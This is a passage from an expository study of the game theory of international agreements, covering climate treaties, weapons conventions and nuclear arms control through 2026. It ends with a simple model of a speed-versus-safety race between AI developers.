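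With 200 countries, the four members gain 0.5 each and the other 196 gain 4 each, for a total of 786. Full cooperation would have brought 39,300. A higher cost of acting makes the stable treaty larger but less useful. If acting cost 149 in a world of 150 countries, all 150 would join, because if one left, the other 149 would gain nothing by acting. But each country would gain only 1 from the treaty.

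Repeated play does not raise the limit in this example. In the theory that Axelrod made popular, any number of patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish whoever defects. Barrett objected that the punishment also hurts the countries that carry it out. Suppose *N* countries have been acting and one skips a round. To punish it, the others stop acting for a round while the offender makes amends by acting alone. Each of the others gets 1 in that round but would get *N* − 3.5 by forgiving the offence. If *N* is five or more, they would rather forgive, so the threat is not credible, although it is always credible when there are only two countries.

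Barrett also used the model to examine a dispute about why states keep treaties. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes thought that states mostly comply because they accept a norm that treaties should be kept, and that sanctions matter little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties require little. Barrett assumed that members always keep their word and still found a limit of four, because no norm obliges a country to join.

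All countries in the model are identical, and the exact limit depends on its simple costs and benefits. Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the consensus on small coalitions rests on particular examples like this one. With other cost curves, larger coalitions can be stable, though they may not cut pollution by much.

### The Montreal Protocol

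In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban and added other substances.

Only a few countries made most of the CFCs. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified the treaty at first, but they included all the major producers. Substitutes were also becoming available. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* quotes a March 1988 letter in which the chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer, still told the US Senate that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month the company announced that it would stop making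 CFCs. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone.

A ban was worthwhile for rich countries even if no other country adopted one. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, so it did not face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Barrett thought the difficulty was in attracting poorer countries and stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

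The negotiators used trade restrictions to address the second problem. The original text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members also had to list products containing these substances and ban those imports too, unless a member objected. Amendments extended the bans to more chemicals.

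Such restrictions can change the result of Barrett's model. Suppose an outsider loses 0.05 for each member that refuses to trade with it. Without counting trade losses, a country is still 2.5 worse off if it joins and acts, so it gains by joining once there are more than 50 members. The treaty can now be stable with four members or with all 200, which resembles a Stag Hunt. The Montreal Protocol reduced the danger of stopping at the smaller number, because it could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The threat to restrict trade was also credible, since members that banned these imports protected their own industries from competitors that had not given up CFCs.

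Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund to help them do so. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every country had ratified the treaty. The effects of the payments and the trade restrictions are hard to separate because both applied at once.

The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. That month they agreed to provide the fund with $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, but the Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong polar winds and considers the recovery on track.

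Since 2016 the treaty has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the earlier gases. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate. A 2022 scientific assessment cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimated that limiting them will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Scientists can check countries' reports by measuring the air, and they have found more of one gas, HFC-23, than the reported emissions can explain. At the November meeting, countries encouraged one another to share such measurements but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

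### Kyoto, Paris and the climate club

Some delegates wanted to use the Montreal Protocol as a model for the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, the first treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Kyoto required industrial countries to cut emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level and set no limits for developing countries. Barrett noted that it resembled the ozone treaty in several ways but had nothing to deter free riders. In *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998), he estimated that its total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts cheaply, but warned that it might not achieve the promised cuts.

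The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President George W. Bush cited that vote when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the difference to how Americans perceived the costs and benefits of the two treaties. The lawyer Daniel Magraw replied that this comparison understates how different the two problems are, and that cost-benefit analysis is an unreliable guide to them.

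In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calculated the carbon price, or charge per ton of carbon dioxide emitted, that countries would set without a treaty. A government that considers only its own country's losses will charge polluters only for the damage done there. If ten equal countries share the damage, each will set its price at a tenth of the efficient level. Using the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus put the world average at about 12 per cent of that level.

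Nordhaus also simulated Kyoto in a 15-region model. He started with the countries that had binding limits and allowed them to leave without penalty. The agreement collapsed in every simulation. Canada did leave, announcing its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit. "There were no penalties for dropping out," Nordhaus said in a lecture reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014).

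The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers developing countries too, but each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nordhaus's *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) classes Paris with Kyoto as a voluntary arrangement that invites free riding. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries met their targets and by 2.8°C under their existing policies. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C. Projections were 3 to 3.5°C when it was adopted, but some of the improvement since then comes from cheaper solar and wind power, which countries have reasons to buy regardless of the agreement.

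Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would each maintain a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, all other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to. The figures are the United States' gains in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
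|---|---|---|---|
| **No tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| **4 per cent tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

When there is no tariff, staying out saves the United States $11.6 billion in the cost of cutting emissions and causes it only $3.4 billion in extra climate damage. The tariff would cost it $15.6 billion if it stayed out, but if it joined, it would gain $36.7 billion from taxing imports from the countries outside. Some of the incentive to join therefore comes at the expense of those countries.

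Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff, because cutting emissions cost them more than the tariff did.

These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs, which is an optimistic assumption about large exporters. No such club exists yet. The closest thing is the European Union's charge on carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement, which took full effect in January 2026. An exporter pays less if it has already paid a carbon price at home, so other governments have some reason to introduce one. But the charge covers only a few industries and does not penalise a country's other exports.

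### Will fear of a catastrophe do instead?

The penalty for free riding might come from the climate itself, if inaction by enough countries would trigger a disaster. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this idea with 30 groups of six students in Germany. Each student started with 40 euros and in each of ten rounds could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the group had paid in 120 euros by the end, its members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

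An equal share of the target was 20 euros, which would leave each student with the other 20.

| Chance of losing the rest | Expected money if all pay 20 euros | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90 per cent** | 20 euros | 4 euros | 5 of 10 |
| **50 per cent** | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| **10 per cent** | 20 euros | 36 euros | 0 of 10 |

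When the risk was 10 per cent, the groups were right not to reach the target, since they could expect to keep more money by taking the risk. When it was 90 per cent, a student who expected the other five to pay 100 euros between them could expect to keep more by paying the last 20. Half of those groups still failed, most by a small amount. The students could not discuss a plan, and those who had paid little early on left the others to make up the difference.

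Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let groups of ten propose nonbinding targets and make nonbinding pledges before they paid. Each player could contribute ten chips that cost 10 cents each and ten that cost 1 euro each, and every chip contributed returned 5 cents to each player. Everyone lost 15 euros if the group contributed too few chips. When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In half of these 20 groups, the players knew only that the loss would be between 10 and 20 euros, and all ten of those groups avoided it.

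When the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the loss, and 16 of them had contributed so little that it was certain. In one version, players proposed an average group target of 166 chips and pledged about 16 each, but contributed fewer than eight.

The incentives explain why. With a known threshold of 150, a player whose chips complete the total can avoid a loss of 15 euros by paying a few more euros. With an unknown threshold, a group that has reached 200 chips is safe, but if one player withholds an expensive chip, the risk of the loss rises by only one percentage point. Withholding it saves the player 95 cents and costs 15 cents on average. Every player has the same incentive to withhold chips, so the total keeps falling.

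On this reasoning, the group can cooperate only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips (15 divided by 0.95). Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with narrower ranges. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss.

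Better science might therefore make cooperation easier, but perhaps too late. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* describes an experiment with rules closer to Milinski's, in which Hurlstone, White and Newell gave groups of five 200 tokens in total. When the players knew that they needed 150 tokens to avoid a loss, 64 per cent of groups contributed that much. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, only 28 per cent did. Other groups started with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was between 145 and 155. They then contributed much more, but only 36 per cent reached 150.

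Students and online volunteers playing for small sums are a poor substitute for governments, which have unequal wealth and can change the rules. But the experiments suggest why countries can agree that a danger is serious and still pledge too little to prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that climate negotiators should rely less on fear of a threshold and more on incentives such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

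### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

Countries were easier to persuade to join a ban on biological weapons, which many generals considered unreliable. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and possession of these weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

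The Soviet government signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business, worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause within a year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments understood the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

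With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating that stays hidden for 17 years only if the discount factor is at least 0.96. This also assumes that the other side would retaliate in kind, but the United States had already decided that it did not want these weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans had secretly kept their programme too. Inspections in both countries might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet violation.

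Inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention would have been harder than under the INF Treaty, because the convention allows countries to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. An inspector who finds anthrax in a laboratory has to work out what it is for. A weapons plant can use the same equipment as a vaccine factory and can be cleaned quickly. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats but could expose commercial and defence secrets. This is an example of the trade-off between transparency and security.

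The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, has much stronger rules. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, though none has ever done so. Like the Montreal Protocol, the convention restricts trade with non-members, here in chemicals that could be used to make weapons. The American chemical industry supported ratification partly because it did not want to lose exports.

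By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last chemical weapons, members had eliminated their entire declared stockpile of more than 72,000 tonnes. The inspectors have had less success with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Acting on that evidence depended on other governments, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from punishment.

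Both conventions now have almost universal membership. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let OPCW teams visit sites that he had concealed, and the organisation said in 2025 that there might be more than 100 such sites. It also reported in 2024 and 2025 that samples from the front in Ukraine contained riot-control gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans in war.

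The biological convention still has no inspectors and only a handful of permanent staff, compared with about 500 at the OPCW. In 2025 the US State Department accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive biological weapons programmes. Russia denies this and has made accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. It took those accusations to the Security Council in 2022, which voted down its proposal for an investigation.

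A working group began meeting in 2023 to discuss ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. Its session in August 2025 ended without agreement. The next month President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and develop an AI system to verify compliance with it. Such a system might help find suspicious patterns in trade or research, but inspectors would probably still need to enter a laboratory to learn what its microbes were for.

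## How the nuclear treaties ended, 1993 to 2026

None of the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear forces is in force today. START II never took effect, the ABM and INF treaties ended when the United States withdrew, and New START expired three years after Russia suspended its participation. These treaties had much better verification than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has lasted for half a century without inspectors.

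### START II and the ABM Treaty

In January 1993, President George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II. It would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Single-warhead missiles are poor targets for a first strike, so the ban would have made both countries safer. But Russia relied more on the banned missiles and would have had to rebuild more of its force.

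The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996, but the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, held it up for years. Some members worried about American missile defences, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose that 40 Russian missiles survived an attack and the United States could shoot down 50 warheads. If each missile carried ten warheads, 350 would get through, but if each carried one, none would. Other members objected to NATO's expansion into central and eastern Europe. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also lists American actions in Kosovo and Iraq among the grievances.

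The Duma finally approved START II in April 2000, on condition that the United States accept a later deadline for the cuts and a set of 1997 agreements clarifying which missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed (Arms Control Association, *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*). Congress never voted on the whole package. President Bill Clinton had not submitted the 1997 agreements, largely because Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, had indicated that they would fail. The Arms Control Association reports that Helms and many other conservative Republicans thought the ABM Treaty wrongly held back American missile defence. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000), of the Carnegie Endowment, predicted that Russia would reject any deal that met the Senate's terms.

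On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. Bush (2001) said that the treaty made it harder for the government to protect Americans against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences.

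The day after the American withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese, 2002) described the declaration as more symbolic than substantive, because Bush and Putin had just signed a new treaty limiting each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. But the new treaty did not ban land-based missiles with several warheads, so Russia could keep them. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear torpedo and other new weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

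### The INF Treaty and New START

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729 and said that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres, the shortest range the treaty covered. Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty, mainly by installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could, in Russia's view, also fire cruise missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019.

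In *Multilateral Arms Races* (2021), the political scientist Zagare argues that the main target of the withdrawal was China. China had never joined the treaty and had built up missiles of the kind the treaty banned, while the United States could not put similar ones on land in Asia. Soon after announcing that it would leave, the Trump administration began calling for a nuclear agreement with both Russia and China. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) also gives competition with China as part of the reason for the withdrawal. The accusation against Russia may still have been a real motive, since a government can have more than one for leaving a treaty.

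New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, replaced START I. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A further limit of 800 included launchers that were not deployed. This made it harder to exceed the warhead limit quickly, because neither side could keep many empty launchers in reserve. The treaty took effect in February 2011 for a ten-year term, and Putin and President Joe Biden used its single extension option to add five years.

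Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join future talks. Putin also said Russia could not let Americans inspect its bases while the West was helping Ukraine attack them with drones. Russia stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States then did the same.

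The State Department found no large-scale breach of the limits after the suspension, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally answered it.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) quotes Trump's call that day for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. The next day, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno blamed Russia and China for the situation. Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said a week later that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

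### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals limit so few of their weapons because inspections can reveal too much. A country can remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government win a war or an arms race.

A simplified example shows how this can prevent an agreement. Suppose a treaty is worth 3 points each to a host and an inspecting state. If the host cheats, it gets 10 points if it succeeds, but if the inspector finds out in time, the treaty ends and the host gets 0. If the chance of finding out in time is *q*, cheating is worth 10(1 − *q*) points to the host on average, so the host complies only if *q* is at least 0.7.

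The inspecting state might also break the treaty, by using what it has learned to attack the host or outbuild it. Suppose this is worth 6*q* − 2 points. A state that knows little about the host would lose by trying, because conflict would harm it too, but once *q* is above 0.83 the inspecting state would gain more than the 3 points it gets from the treaty. The treaty can therefore last only if *q* is between 0.70 and 0.83. The range disappears if cheating becomes more tempting or inspections reveal more secrets.

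| | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe for the host |
|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 70 per cent | 83 per cent |
| **Successful cheating is worth 30** | 90 per cent | 83 per cent |
| **Breaking the treaty is worth 10*q* − 2 to the inspector** | 70 per cent | 50 per cent |

Concessions can sometimes solve the problem. In the second case, let *q* be 0.95 and suppose the host gives the inspecting state 1 point. The host then gets 2 from complying and 1.5 from cheating, while the inspecting state gets 4 from the treaty and 3.7 from breaking it. In the third case, cheating is worth 10 − 10*q* to the host and breaking the treaty is worth 10*q* − 2 to the inspecting state. No concession is large enough, because these add up to 8 whatever the value of *q*, and the treaty is worth only 6 to the two states together.

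If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some level of inspection would always work, however tempting it was to cheat. The upper threshold also doesn't matter if satellites and spies can provide enough information by themselves, because the host then doesn't need to let anyone in.

Weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian products need more intrusive inspections. The risk these inspections pose to the host depends on what else is at the site. For example, Coe and Vaynman expect a ban on making uranium and plutonium for bombs to be easier to agree than a ban on turning them into weapons. The materials come from a few large plants, whereas work on the weapons could take place at many military bases.

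They also think that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. The INF negotiators had found a ban easier to verify than a limit. Both views can be right, because a ban makes cheating easier to prove but also increases the advantage of undetected cheating.

### Iraq, battleships and satellites

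Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters.

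Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places connected with Saddam's safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the security agency that guarded him and had hidden the weapons programmes. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. This is good evidence that he obstructed the visits to protect himself and the regime, though Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended and may have wanted to protect that option.

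Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in dockyards that spies could watch. They made no similar agreement on armies or aircraft, partly because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making military ones. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain refused to be inspected because some of its military stocks were dangerously low. It had promised to defend France, and British officials feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

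Coe and Vaynman also compare a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers with the SALT accords of 1972. They credit SALT's success to satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without inspectors. But the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles in 1964 and ahead in silos by 1972, so it had another reason to prefer the later deal.

The INF talks are a similar case. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The final treaty protected secrets better, for example by using a sensor at the Soviet missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of legal ones. By then the Soviet Union also had a new leader, who wanted a treaty much more than his predecessors had.

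The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The records show that governments worried about inspections in each case, but it is harder to tell how much of the spending would have stopped if inspections had been safe.

### Did monitoring cause the treaties to fail?

Coe and Vaynman wrote mainly about why governments fail to make agreements, and their theory explains less well why agreements end. Verification had little to do with the end of the ABM Treaty. The United States left because it openly wanted to build the national missile defence that the treaty banned, and the radars for such a defence are large and easy to see. New threats and new technology explain that decision better than fear of cheating or spying.

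START II failed largely because of domestic politics in both countries. Senator Jesse Helms objected to the limits on missile defence themselves, so perfect inspections would not have won him over. This contradicts Coe and Vaynman's view that domestic opposition matters only because safe inspections are usually too weak to satisfy hawks.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, but American intelligence detected the new Russian missile anyway. The two governments could not settle the dispute that followed. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container, but American officials replied that this could not show the missile's range. Inspectors might have helped settle the dispute, but they could not have changed American worries about China. Wolfsthal (2020) argues that American monitoring and the ability to respond in time helped prevent Russia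 from gaining a clear military advantage through its violations. If so, late detection of cheating did not cause the treaty to end.

New START fits the theory best, though the dispute over Ukraine seems to have mattered more than the risk of spying. Putin's complaint about drones was a claim that inspections had become unsafe, and a war can lower the upper threshold in this way. But American inspectors had visited Russian bases for nine years before the pandemic, Putin's formal conditions concerned Ukraine and the British and French arsenals, and both sides stayed at or near the limits for almost six years without inspections. Weisiger (2024) notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that discussions of arms control tend to focus on verification, but that rivals first have to be willing to negotiate.

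The theory is more useful for judging what could replace New START. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory in the near future. One of its researchers has proposed that countries rely on satellites instead and cooperate to make their missiles and bombers easier to count.

### A third large arsenal

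American officials increasingly object that a treaty with Russia alone leaves China free to build. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that American nuclear forces were inadequate for confronting Russia and China at the same time. If the United States wanted as many warheads as both rivals together, and Russia insisted on equality with the United States, no limit could satisfy both. If each started with 1,550 warheads and China had 600, the United States would build up to 2,150, Russia would match it, the United States would then need 2,750, and so on.

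Deterrence does not require this, because by Schelling's standard each country needs only enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. RAND thinks an immediate arms race is unlikely, partly because Washington and Moscow now seem more confident that they could retaliate than they were during the Cold War.

Zagare analyses three-way arms races as a Prisoner's Dilemma with three players. A state that holds back gives up 1 unit of payoff and creates 2 units, which all three states share equally. This is the public goods game with a multiplier of 2.

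| Number of other states that hold back | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from arming |
|---|---|---|
| **Two** | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| **One** | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| **None** | −0.33 | 0.00 |

Each state does better by arming, whatever the others do. But two states that hold back together get 0.33 each, compared with 0 in a three-way race. In general, a group of *m* states out of *n* gains by holding back if *m* is greater than *n*/*r*, where *r* is the benefit of one state's restraint divided by its cost. With three states and an *r* of 2, any two can gain by holding back together. If *r* falls to 1.4, no pair can, although all three would still gain if they all held back.

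In this model, two countries can sustain a treaty without the third only while they benefit enough from their own restraint. A larger Chinese arsenal could reduce that benefit for the United States, because more of the danger would come from a country outside the treaty.

A pair that cooperates can also offer the third state a larger share of the benefits to join. In Zagare's example, the three states would have a total of 3 points if none of them armed. The pair could offer the third state 1.67, more than the 1.33 it gets by arming, and still keep 0.67 each. But each member of the pair could do better by arming, so the arrangement depends on both keeping their promise not to arm.

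Zagare sees a similar process in the naval talks between the wars. At Washington in 1921 the United States and Britain agreed on equal fleets and offered Japan 60 percent of the tonnage each of them would have. Japan wanted 70 percent, but accepted after they let it keep a new battleship and promised not to fortify bases in parts of the Pacific. In 1927 the Americans and the British could not agree on what counted as equality in smaller warships, and the talks failed. They settled the matter in 1929, and Japan joined them in a treaty the next year. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

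The United States and Russia no longer have an agreement that China could join, and China does not want equal limits. On the day New START expired, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China would not take part in nuclear disarmament talks for the time being because its forces were nowhere near as large as those of the United States and Russia. Chinese officials consider it unfair to ask for restraint from the country with the smallest arsenal of the three. China also ties arms control talks to other disputes. In 2024 it suspended talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

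In *The 700 Club*, the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis (2026) gives the latest official American stockpile figures: 3,748 warheads for the United States, about 4,600 for Russia and more than 600 for China. An equal limit of 600 would require the United States and Russia to give up more than 80 per cent of their warheads, while a limit of 3,748 would let China build up to six times as many as it has. Inspections would probably also be riskier for China, because an attacker that learned where its weapons were would have fewer to destroy.

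### The Shenzhen declaration and the limit of 700

In May 2026 Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing and raised the idea of limiting American, Russian and Chinese warheads. Trump reported "a very positive response", though the Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) noted that China had previously been unenthusiastic about such a pact. That spring's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022.

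Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their statement, which has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The first repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The second promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and did not mention a treaty. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

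That morning Trump had told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts would be hard for him to make. Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. He may have left it out to be polite to his guests, so the omission is only weak evidence of a change in policy. The three countries, with Britain and France, have held regular nuclear discussions since 2010 without agreeing on any limits.

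Two days after the summit, Lewis proposed that each president pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old New START limit, as long as the other two did the same. None of the three would have to give anything up.

| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States (2022)** | 396 | 220 | 43 | 659 |
| **Russia (2022)** | 310 | about 160 | up to 70 | 540 |
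| **China (2025)** | 400 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 492 |
| **China with every launcher loaded** | 550 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 642 |

Lewis argues that satellites could check the pledge, so it would not need inspectors. That would avoid the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, although missiles on vehicles are harder to count than those in silos. Uncertainty about which Chinese silos contain missiles would not matter at first, because China would be under the limit even if all of them did. China's H-6N bomber is hard to classify under rules written for American and Russian aircraft.

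The pledge's main weakness is that it would not limit warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to those on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. None of this would require more missiles. The Interim Agreement of 1972 did not limit warheads either, and the superpowers responded by putting more on each missile. Lewis accepts that the pledge would not stop China from moving towards equality in warheads, but hopes it would give the three governments time to talk before they commit to larger forces.

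In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, proposes a broader freeze that would include Britain and France. Each country would also promise not to add warheads to its existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could not verify that promise for missiles because they cannot detect how many warheads are inside. Kimball reported in December 2026 that the United States was not negotiating with either Russia or China.

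## Models of a race to build advanced AI, 2013 to 2026

Nuclear treaties limited weapons that governments had already built and knew to be dangerous. The developers of advanced AI do not know how dangerous their product will be, and rushing to build it adds to the danger. Since 2013 researchers have adapted the theory of arms races to this problem. Most of their models include a trade-off between speed and safety, which a small example can show.

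### How the risk decides the game

Two developers each choose to work carefully or fast. Winning is worth 10 points and losing is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a developer that goes fast alone always wins. If both work carefully, there is no risk of catastrophe. If either goes fast, there is a chance *r* of a catastrophe, in which neither wins and each loses 10 points.

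If both are careful, each expects 5 points. A developer that goes fast alone expects 10(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 10 − 20*r*, and its careful rival expects −10*r*. If both go fast, each expects 5(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 5 − 15*r*.

| | Risk of 0.1 | Risk of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 5 | 5 |
| **Fast against a careful rival** | 8 | 2 |
| **Both fast** | 3.5 | −1 |
| **Careful against a fast rival** | −1 | −4 |

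The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma when the risk is 0.1 and a Stag Hunt when it is 0.4. The game changes from one to the other at a risk of 0.25, where going fast alone is worth 5, the same as when both sides are careful.

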